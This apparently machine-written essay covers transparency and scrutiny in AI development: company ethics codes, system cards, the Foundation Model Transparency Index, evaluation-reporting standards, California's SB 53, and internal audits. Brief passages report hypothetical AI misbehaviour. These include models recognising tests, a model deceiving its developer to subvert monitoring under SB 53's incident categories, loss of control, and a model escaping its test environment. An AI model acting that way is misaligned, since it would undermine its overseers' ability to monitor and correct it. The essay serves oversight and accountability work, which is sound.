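# Transparency and continuous scrutiny in AI development: what internal review, external audit and public disclosure can achieve

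## What company AI codes mean by transparency

A corporate AI ethics code is a public statement of the principles a company intends to follow when it builds, sells or uses artificial intelligence. Most codes are short lists of headings such as fairness, safety, privacy and accountability, with a sentence or two under each, and they rarely attach any consequence to a breach. Nearly all include transparency, which is generally a promise to let other people see something of how an AI system works or how its maker behaves. The practical value of that promise depends on scrutiny, the critical examination of a system or its developer by someone able to find fault.

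The codes began to appear around 2016, according to de Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*. That year several of the largest technology firms, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, formed the Partnership on AI, whose members commit to a shared list of principles. Google and the German software company SAP released their own codes in 2018. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, connect the wave of codes to public fears that AI would take jobs, be used maliciously, spread bias unnoticed and escape accountability. Governments responded by appointing expert committees, and companies that relied on AI responded by publishing codes.

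Jobin and colleagues collected 84 sets of AI principles or guidelines, 88% of them released after 2016. Companies wrote 19, more than any other kind of issuer, and government agencies wrote 18. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68 and the avoidance of harm in 60.

The figure of 73 shows only that nearly all issuers used the word "transparency" or a related term. The researchers grouped eight terms under one heading, among them explainability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing", so a document that offered only to label chatbots would have counted the same as one that offered to publish source code. The passages themselves differed widely. Some issuers wanted developers to reveal source code, while others wanted to know how developers use data, where a system's limits lie, who is responsible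 for it, or how much money had gone into AI. Their reasons also differed. Most presented transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, some had legal reasons or hoped to win trust, and a few tied it to democratic participation.

### Five promises under one word

The meaning of transparency can vary even within one company. Microsoft's current list of principles, *Principles and approach*, says "AI systems should be understandable", while its help page *What is responsible AI?* says the creators of AI "should be open about the usage and limitations of AI". The first describes the system and the second the conduct of the people who make it, so a company could honour either while ignoring the other. The codes make five different promises when sorted by what someone would have to do to keep them.

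The least demanding form of transparency is notice, which means telling people that they are dealing with AI. Microsoft (2022) made it one of three transparency goals in its Responsible AI Standard, which turns the company's principles into internal rules for product teams. The goal covers systems that impersonate human interaction, unless the use of AI is obvious from the circumstances, and systems that produce images, audio or video that could pass for authentic. Teams must label such output if people will use it outside the system. They must also devise a way to test whether people exposed to the system know that AI is involved.

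Under the Standard's goal on intelligibility, a team whose system informs decisions about people must identify who will use the output to decide and whom the decision will affect. Both groups should be able to interpret the system's behaviour and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. The team chooses how to measure whether they can and sets criteria for release. If the system misses those criteria, the team consults its reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap. Google's 2018 principles, which it has since rewritten, included a looser commitment to provide "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal". A right of appeal matters because it lets people use the explanation to challenge the decision.

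IBM favours disclosing data and methods. In its Principles for Trust and Transparency, it calls on the industry to reveal who does the training, "what data was used in that training" and, most importantly, what lies behind a recommendation. IBM adds on a companion page that the best way to promote transparency is "through disclosure". The closest goal in the Microsoft Standard requires teams to publish a system's capabilities, intended uses, limitations and evidence of accuracy, but not its training data. Teams must review this documentation every year, or whenever the product changes in certain ways. By contrast, OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter that it was publishing most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

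A company can also report on its own conduct. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) states that between July 2025 and June 2026 the company carried out more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", its category for applications that could do people significant harm, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. Such figures show how much reviewing was done but not how strict it was.

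Companies seem least willing to make the remaining promise, which is to let others examine how they develop AI. Jobin and colleagues found that proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while the private sector mostly suggested technical solutions. None of the three transparency goals in Microsoft's 2022 Standard provides for an outside examiner. The product team designs the tests, runs them, documents the results and consults colleagues if a system falls short. Microsoft's practice has since gone further. In its 2026 report, the company describes work with third-party evaluators, joint research with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and an alliance with 18 universities for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Over the same year, it also rewrote the Standard, with separate chapters for the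 AI it develops and the AI it only deploys.

### Explainable, disclosed, auditable

Transparency, disclosure, explainability and auditability are different things, so using the words loosely causes confusion. Transparency, the broadest term, means making information about an AI system or its developer available to people who can use it. Disclosure is the release of specific information, to the public or to a limited group. Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand why a system gave a particular output. Auditability is the degree to which records, access and procedures let an independent party check a system or its developer. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?* that people often conflate these ideas, and stress that a system can be auditable whether or not it is transparent or explainable.

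Suppose an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants and gives each rejected applicant a short reason, such as too little sales experience or no second language. The tool is explainable, and applicants may find the reasons useful. But a regulator who wants to know whether the tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men can't tell from individual explanations and has to compare results across thousands of applicants. That requires the stored scores, a record of which version of the model produced them, and permission to run test applications. If the vendor keeps no logs and forbids testing, nobody can audit the tool, even though it is explainable. Nobody has checked the explanations either, so one that cites sales experience may sound plausible even if something else determined the score.

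A system can also be auditable without being explainable. A vendor might sell a ranking system that no engineer can explain, yet keep complete records and give an auditor free access. The auditor could measure the rejection rates without learning why the system prefers one applicant to another. Disclosure alone gives a regulator neither the measurements nor the explanation. The vendor could publish forty pages on its training data and leave outsiders no way to confirm any of it. Auditability only makes an audit possible, and a tool with complete logs may never be audited.

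### Three sources of opacity

In her 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three obstacles to making algorithms transparent: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical literacy, and the nature of machine learning itself.

Secrecy is the most familiar obstacle to transparency. A company withholds its methods to protect a competitive advantage or to stop people from gaming the system. Disclosing data and methods addresses this directly, as does letting an outsider examine them in confidence. A company that reports on its own conduct also reveals something about its internal decisions, but only as much as it chooses.

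Technical illiteracy is a different problem. Few people can read code, so a company can publish everything and still leave most readers uninformed. Notice and plain-language explanations help, as do experts who read the material on the public's behalf.

Machine learning models can be opaque even to experts. A model computes its output from a very large number of weights that no person chose, and the calculation need not resemble any chain of reasons a human would give. In one of Burrell's examples, an engineer can print the weight that a spam filter gives to each word, but the list does not explain why a given message is spam. Companies that promise to explain outputs are addressing this kind of opacity, and they need new techniques as well as candour to do so. De Laat describes some of these techniques, including SHAP values, which derive from game theory and estimate how much each feature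 of a case pushed the prediction up or down. Another is the "nearest counterfactual", the most similar case that received a different result, which could show a person who was refused a loan what small change would have altered the outcome. Where such tools cannot explain an output, an examiner can still test what the system does without understanding how it works.

Burrell's division makes it easier to notice when a company addresses the wrong obstacle to transparency. For example, an illustrated guide to how neural networks learn is a reasonable response to technical illiteracy, but it doesn't help someone who has asked what data the company used.

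### The OECD wording

In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, a set of principles that companies have used as a reference point. *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI* (Hagemann and Leclerc, 2020) recorded IBM's support for the OECD principles alongside the company's own principles.

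The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* sets out four commitments for those who build and run AI. They should foster a general understanding of its capabilities and limits, and make people aware when they are interacting with it, including at work. Where it is "feasible and useful", they should give plain information about the data, factors or logic behind an output. They should also give people harmed by an output the information they need to challenge it. Compared with the company codes, the principle covers notice and explanation thoroughly and disclosure in part. Because the last commitment states a purpose, it provides a rough test of whether an explanation is good enough, which a statement such as "AI systems should be understandable" does not. The explanation has to give people the particular facts they need to contest a decision, in time to use them.

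According to the OECD, transparency does not in general extend to releasing proprietary code or datasets, because they may be too technically complex to help anyone understand an outcome, and because trade secrets or other intellectual property rights may protect them. In Burrell's terms, the first ground is illiteracy and the second is secrecy. Complexity is a fair reason for not giving source code to a rejected loan applicant, but it doesn't justify withholding the code from a specialist who can read it, which leaves only the claim of secrecy. The OECD passage concerns what people need in order to understand a decision about themselves, so it leaves open what an auditor should see.

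The OECD also notes that making a system explainable may require a developer to reduce the number of variables to what people can follow, which can lower accuracy, and that the expense may burden small firms most. These constraints are real, but they also make it easier for a reluctant company to explain less than it could, because the company itself will usually judge what is feasible.

Other public documents share this weakness. Sebastião and Dias (2025), in *AI Transparency*, compared the OECD text with China's national AI plan, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the European Union's AI Act. They looked for five ways of framing transparency: as understandable systems, accountability, user awareness, documentation, and compliance with law and ethics. They found that priorities varied with each document's political setting and that the documents generally lacked concrete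 guidance on how to put transparency into practice.

### The charge of ethics washing

If governments struggle to be concrete, it is reasonable to doubt that companies will bind themselves. The harshest form of this doubt is the accusation of ethics washing, a term modelled on greenwashing. De Laat, following Bietti, defines it as the "self-interested adoption of appearances of ethical behaviour" by technology companies. He also cites Wagner's suspicion that companies use the language of ethics to weaken or prevent regulation.

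Computer Weekly's *AI experts question tech industry’s ethical commitments* reports a milder criticism, which does not assume bad faith, from two researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute. Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that most AI principles are so abstract that they "provide few specific recommendations". Sandra Wachter calls fairness, transparency and similar principles "essentially contested concepts", meaning that everyone endorses them but people disagree deeply about what they involve. She adds that companies will have to trade them off, for instance transparency against privacy, or explainability against accuracy.

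Mittelstadt's complaint and Wachter's have different implications. If the problem is abstraction, more detail will fix it. The Atlantic Council's *Getting from commitment to content in AI and data ethics* (2021) offers medicine as the precedent. Informed consent also began as a general principle, which ethicists broke into three conditions: the patient receives the relevant information, understands it, and decides without undue pressure. Review boards, hospital committees and professional bodies then spent decades working out what each condition requires, with different answers for an emergency ward and a research trial. The Atlantic Council concludes that a company must settle why it owes transparency, to whom, and in what form, and that a commitment without such content amounts to little more than ethics washing. But if the problem is that people disagree about what a principle means, more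 detail will expose the disagreement without ending it, and somebody must have the authority to decide. Medicine had institutions with that authority, but Mittelstadt argues, according to de Laat, that AI developers lack them, along with shared professional norms and mechanisms of accountability.

The Microsoft Standard of 2022 is decent evidence that a company can write a concrete AI code. It names groups of people and includes measurements, release criteria and review dates. It is weaker on authority, because each team writes the criteria that its own system must meet.

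De Laat searched the web for what 24 firms reported about carrying out their AI principles. All had publicly committed to such principles and had the expertise to build their own AI. Seven, including Apple, Samsung and Sony, had published nothing on this. Fourteen of the 24, including those seven, showed no concrete steps in internal governance, although De Laat treats two of the 14, the consultancies Accenture and McKinsey, as special cases because their business is advising others. Two more had only made their teams more diverse. The remaining eight had set up some kind of ethics committee, team or advisory group. Half of the 24 had produced no training courses or materials for responsible AI.

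Google, Microsoft and IBM were far ahead of the rest. All three had trained staff on a large scale and built working software to detect bias, explain predictions and protect data, much of it open source. They had also proposed standard formats for documenting datasets, models and services. De Laat concluded that the charge of mere ethics washing does not hold for these three companies.

His evidence supports that conclusion within limits. He could count only what companies chose to publish, so he would miss work that a firm kept private and give credit for published tools that the firm's own engineers ignored. The motives were mixed, as he says himself, because outside programmers improve open code and a popular tool attracts customers to the company's paid services, but the tools are still real. A greater difficulty is that tools and documents are evidence of effort, but not necessarily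 of results. *All that glitters is not gold*, a 2022 review of AI principles, contains little evidence that such principles have any measurable utility.

The three leaders also did best on the promises that a company can keep without giving up control. Their software helps with explanation, and their documentation formats help with disclosure. Smaller firms had gone further in admitting outsiders. SAP, Salesforce and, less formally, the research company DeepMind combined an internal ethics body with outside advisers. Google, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Facebook had only internal bodies. They surely talked to outsiders too, but de Laat thought such noncommittal contacts showed little willingness to give anyone else influence. As of 2021, then, the accusation was wrong about the three leading firms' work on explanation but had considerable force about their openness to outside examination.

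About ten of the companies had publicly called for government regulation of AI, which seems to count against the accusation that their codes exist to prevent it. Most of them wanted regulation confined to high-risk uses, however, and a sceptic could answer that supporting a narrow law is one way to avoid a broad one. The companies' public statements don't show which interpretation is right.

### The companies and their examiners

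De Laat left OpenAI out of his sample because it had only just begun operating commercially. The field has changed since then, and much of the argument about transparency now concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That argument often involves two outside bodies. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures what frontier models can do on their own and reviews developers' claims about risk. The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has tested leading models before and after release under agreements with their developers.

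Regulators can rely on legal duties, whereas METR and the institute have relied largely on cooperation. The most extensive duties are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. As Verma and colleagues explain, the Act requires technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems. It also provides for "notified bodies", independent organisations that member states designate to check some of those systems before they reach the market. A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, with the European Commission as supervisor.

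## What companies publish about their models

Most documents developers publish about their AI models descend from templates researchers proposed in 2018 and 2019. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a standard set of questions about a dataset, such as who collected it, how, and why. A year later, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed the model card, a short sheet stating what a trained model is for, how well it performs and where people should not rely on it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) describes several competing formats, including "nutrition labels" for datasets and factsheets that record compliance information. Model cards became common, but the other formats saw little use. Reuel and colleagues suspect this is because developers worried about exposing unlawful uses of training data.

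The model card grew into the system card, which also covers the safeguards around a model and, at frontier developers, a long series of tests for dangerous capabilities. Two newer kinds of document accompany it. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out in advance which capabilities a company would treat as dangerous and what precautions it would then take. In a risk report, a company estimates how much danger its models pose and argues for that estimate.

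Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how such an argument works. Its chapter on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend, consists mainly of eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. Four narrower claims support it, including one based on the company's experience with earlier models. The chapter also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise when they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. The numbering lets a critic reject one claim and trace which conclusions depend on it.

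### Reading a system card

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, for example, includes results unfavorable to the model. Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, in extended conversations about surveillance and about influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent carrying out tasks on a computer, without the safeguards it adds in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. The summary also connects some tests to decisions. Anthropic treats the model as having dangerous capabilities related to known chemical and biological weapons but not to novel ones, and has released it with the same biological safeguards as two earlier models.

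Readers must take other statements in the summary on trust. One is that Opus 5.5 remains far from substituting for Anthropic's research staff. As evidence, the company says its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, but outsiders can't repeat measurements of Anthropic's own work. It adds that external testing was consistent with this view, but doesn't name the tester or the test. Anthropic also says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (jailbreaks are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards). This is only as reassuring as the search was thorough, which depends on who searched, for how long and with what access.

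Many findings in system cards are comparisons with other models, which makes a card hard to read alone. On chemical and biological tests, Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1, so to interpret that result readers also need Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), published three weeks earlier. Following a trend across several cards is riskier still. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* warns that scores from its older system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because the company's policies, graders and datasets change.

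A card can also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) opens with a list of corrections that the company made two days after publishing the first version. The errors included mislabelled figures and the wrong setting for Fable 5's best result on one test. They were small, and the list lets anyone who quoted the first version see what changed.

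The largest gap concerns how companies make their models. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* noted that Anthropic had published a lengthy card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but had not disclosed their architecture, training data, training methods or parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model, a rough measure of its size). Readers could still learn a good deal from the card about how the models behaved in Anthropic's tests.

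Detailed disclosure gives outsiders something to dispute. On his blog, Mowshowitz (2026) went through Anthropic's November card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Under one heading, he complained that readers were being "gaslit" about one of the company's threat models.

### How the Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers started in 2023, tries to compare how open companies are, which a single card cannot show. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators to score the makers of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which other products can be built. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains the current set. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks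 and release; and 36 cover its distribution and use.

Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and a sample answer. A company earns one point if its disclosure meets the definition and none otherwise. One indicator covers the five largest sources of licensed training data, and another covers the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk unacceptable. A company can sometimes earn the point without supplying the information if it states that it doesn't have it and names the party that does. This helps a developer that rents computers from a cloud provider and never sees the energy figures.

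For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write a report covering all 100 indicators and had four weeks, or up to six on request. The team compiled reports on six others from public sources. It used an AI agent to find material that people had missed, then checked what the agent found. Two researchers separately scored every indicator for every company. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion.

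Each company then received its provisional scores, with reasons, and had a week to begin responding. Companies clarified, corrected or updated an average of 18.9 disclosures at this stage, and the average score rose by nearly ten points. The final scores therefore depend partly on how much effort a company puts into the exercise. This is a weakness if the aim is to measure what the public could already find, but it also means the Index causes some disclosure as well as recording it.

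The remaining ten companies received no score. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined to take part, though Microsoft publishes detailed counts of its internal reviews.

### What the scores show

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Who prepared the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The Index team |
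| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Seven companies; the team for the other six |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the history of the Index and fits the company's stated principle that developers should reveal what data they train on. Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last in 2025 with 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Wan and colleagues suggest that the major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, and the French developer Mistral's fell from 55 to 18.

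Companies are most secretive about training data, computing power, and what happens to a model after release. On average they earned 15% of the points for the properties of their training data, 25% for usage data and 26% for computing power. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test the model, although a model may do well on questions simply because they were in its training data. Wan and colleagues attribute some of the secrecy to copyright lawsuits over data and to the view that computing power is a competitive advantage.

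Companies evidently still have some choice under these pressures, since IBM earned all 34 points for the inputs to its model while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. But IBM may have had less to lose by disclosing. It put the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models at about $10 million, and developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that outsiders believe used the most.

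The fall in the average from 58 to about 40 is a poor measure of how much companies' behaviour changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and only nine stayed the same. The team deliberately made some indicators stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities for which it specifically optimised the model. The mix of companies also changed. Reports that the team compiled scored about half as much on average as those that companies wrote, partly because a company can add information that nobody outside could have found. The rise in 2024 is also suspect because that was the first year in which companies wrote their own reports.

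Some of the decline seems real. Seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 got lower scores in 2025. Mistral's sharp drop is hard to interpret, because it stopped writing its own report and the model assessed changed from one with downloadable weights to one without. Meta wrote a report in both years, so its drop is stronger evidence of a real decline. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and did not repeat the account of restricted behaviours that it had given for Llama 2. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025.

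The Index also measures disclosure, not safety. A company earns the same point for disclosing a lax risk threshold as for disclosing a strict one, so IBM's lead over Anthropic is not evidence that IBM's models are safer or better tested.

No 2026 edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* appears to have been released. In July 2026, the project's website (Stanford CRFM, 2025) still showed the December 2025 results, and the journal article by Wan and colleagues (2026) presents the same edition. The next edition may have less information to draw on, because the share of companies agreeing to write reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

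### Test results without the test

The Index records whether a company discloses its evaluations but says less about whether a reader could interpret them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for this purpose after consulting 23 experts. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, a benchmark being a fixed set of questions or tasks. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

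- the threat to which the test is relevant
- how the testers built and graded it
- how they drew out the model's best performance, a process known as elicitation
- the results and their uncertainty
- a comparison with human performance
- the interpretation of the results

If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report. STREAM covers only how a test is reported, so a badly designed test could still score well if it is clearly described.

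*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025 and all came out before STREAM. All three researchers had worked on the standard. For most tests, two of them made separate judgements, and the researchers sent the results to the companies for comment.

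Of 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly somewhere in the three reports, eight of them fully, but the good practice was scattered. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met five of 19.

Some of the missing details would have changed a reader's impression of the model. The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed improvement but not whether the new level was worrying. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of one test, but it is much more informative than the original.

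The o3 case concerns the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% in a format with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends requiring the model to select every correct choice, which is considerably harder. When SecureBio ran the test that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format may therefore have hidden a real improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the result, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report.

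Anthropic's report on Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example questions. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps, and these two abilities imply different levels of danger.

None of the three reports included an example question from any of these tests or a full account of elicitation. Arguably the worst omission is that none specified what combination of results would have led the company to a different conclusion, so readers can't tell whether the tests could have changed it. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine them into a verdict. Reed and colleagues caution that they examined only three reports from a short period, that reasonable people could score them differently, and that reporting seems to have become more detailed over time.

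### What only the developer can report

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues examined reporting on seven social impacts: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who label data or moderate content. They studied 186 reports that developers had released with their models and 183 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.72 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.62. A 2026 version of the paper draws on 248 third-party sources and reaches the same broad conclusion.

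The sampling explains part of this gap. The researchers found the third-party sources by searching for evaluations of these subjects, and kept only peer-reviewed papers from the main search. But a developer's report scored zero on every subject it didn't cover. The averages therefore compare specialist studies with general release documents, and they don't show that outsiders are nearly four times as rigorous when both groups study the same subject.

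The trends within companies are harder to dismiss. Meta's reporting on bias scored 3 for the first two Llama models and 1 for Llama 4. Across all developers, reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. The quarterly figures fluctuate because each covers few models. Reporting on bias recovered somewhat in the third quarter of 2025, but reporting on environmental impact did not.

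Interviews with developers suggest that companies left some of these gaps deliberately. One interviewee said that bias was not a priority and that the company played it down because of the political climate. Another said that companies avoid reporting environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Other gaps have more innocent causes, such as a lack of reliable methods for measuring privacy risks, or a cloud provider that won't reveal where its data centre is.

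Outsiders can test a released model for bias without its developer's help, but they depend on the developer to tell them how much electricity the training used, or how many people labelled the data and in which countries. Only about 12% of developers' reports covered this labour, and third parties rarely examined it. So disclosure is still needed even as independent testing grows. According to one interviewee, the market can't be relied on to produce it, because companies often run such evaluations only when they help to sell a product or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us".

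### Duties to publish and report

California was the first US state to legislate on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency to gather evidence for later regulation.

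California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. In the bill's findings, the Legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may also pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights from theft. The company must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators.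 It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how it has assessed the risk from using models internally. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are unlawful, and each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

SB 53 gives legal force to documents that were previously voluntary, so a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. But the company still writes the framework and can choose weak commitments. The transparency report only has to contain summaries, so a developer could probably comply while leaving out the human comparison or sample question that STREAM recommends.

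SB 53 also does little about training data, the area where the Transparency Index found companies most secretive. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, according to the legislative digest in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of theirs, as Wan and colleagues note.

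The incident-reporting duty is much narrower than its name suggests. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

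A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

Thieves could therefore copy a frontier model's weights without triggering the duty to report, as long as nobody was hurt. A model that escaped its test environment and broke into another company's computers might not trigger it either, unless it had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". This spares companies from reporting trivial events, but near misses are often the most useful incidents to study because people can learn from them before anyone gets hurt.

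Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will see only the anonymised summaries that the office must publish each year from 2027.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that they occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers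 and publish annual reports. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

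## Review inside the company

Laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to report certain incidents, but a company can report only what its staff have noticed. Much of what outsiders learn therefore depends on internal review, which is examination by the developer's own staff or by a body the developer controls.

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out a detailed procedure for internal review. They argued that outside auditors tend to arrive after a system has already affected people, and can do little more than send it inputs and study the outputs. Employees can examine the training data and unfinished versions of the model, and can interview the engineers who made each decision. Because they can do this before release, they can also get the design changed or the project cancelled. Some developers have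 since begun to show outside evaluators unpublished material, but outsiders still can't change the product.

### A photo booth, stage by stage

Raji and colleagues divide internal review into five stages and illustrate them with an imaginary consultancy. The consultancy has adopted five AI principles, including justice and privacy, and a client wants it to build a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. Since nobody built the booth, the example shows how the procedure is supposed to run but not how well it works.

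In the first stage, scoping, the auditors read the product team's requirements and the company's principles but barely examine the system itself. They write an ethical review of the intended use, covering who it is likely to affect and how, and a social impact assessment that rates how severe the harm could be. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and people from marginalised groups to take part, because developers have trouble seeing their own assumptions. At this point the booth looks nearly harmless, since the worst likely outcome is a customer who feels annoyed or left out.

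In the mapping stage, the auditors record who built what, interview the engineers and collect the project's history. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a technique from safety engineering in which a team lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. In the booth example, they find that the smile detector will fail more often for some autistic people, for people whose culture treats a photograph as a formal occasion, and for anyone who wants a serious portrait.

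The auditors then collect artifacts, the documents that the product team should have produced by now. If a document on their checklist is missing, they can write it themselves or make the team write it. For the booth they need a model card and a datasheet for CelebA, the public collection of celebrity photographs used to train the detector. The datasheet shows that nearly four-fifths of the people pictured are 45 or younger and that the mix of skin tones is very uneven. The model card reveals that people could misuse the detector by treating a smile as proof of happiness.

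The auditors do most of their hands-on work in the testing stage. They use the list of possible failures to decide what to test first, and they choose images likely to make the detector go wrong. They rate each risk by combining its likelihood with its severity. In the example, the booth threatens two of the company's principles: privacy, because faces are biometric data, and justice, because the detector performs worse for groups who rarely appeared in the training photographs.

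In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The company might retrain the detector on more varied photographs, turn the automatic trigger off by default, explain how it stores the pictures, and then approve the booth. It might cancel a second imaginary project, a tool that screens families for child abuse. The auditors keep all the paperwork in a "design history file", an idea from the medical device industry, so that someone can later reconstruct the decisions.

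The procedure does not specify how close to equal the error rates must be before the booth is acceptable. Raji and colleagues raise this question and hope that ethics will develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. Until then, the people who want to launch the product will help decide what counts as good enough. The procedure also assumes that someone has already chosen the right system to examine, which is harder than it sounds.

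### Fourteen weeks at AstraZeneca

For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed an audit at AstraZeneca, a drug company with more than 76,000 employees. They sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people over 12 months. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which is a reason for some caution, although several findings are unflattering to the company.

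AstraZeneca's board published principles for ethical data and AI in November 2020. In the last quarter of 2021, the company hired a professional services firm to find out whether staff were following them. Although the firm was external, the audit served as an internal review because AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the work and the results went to the company's own decision-makers. The firm used interviews and documents to examine how the company governed AI overall, and then selected projects. Although it tested no AI systems, the audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

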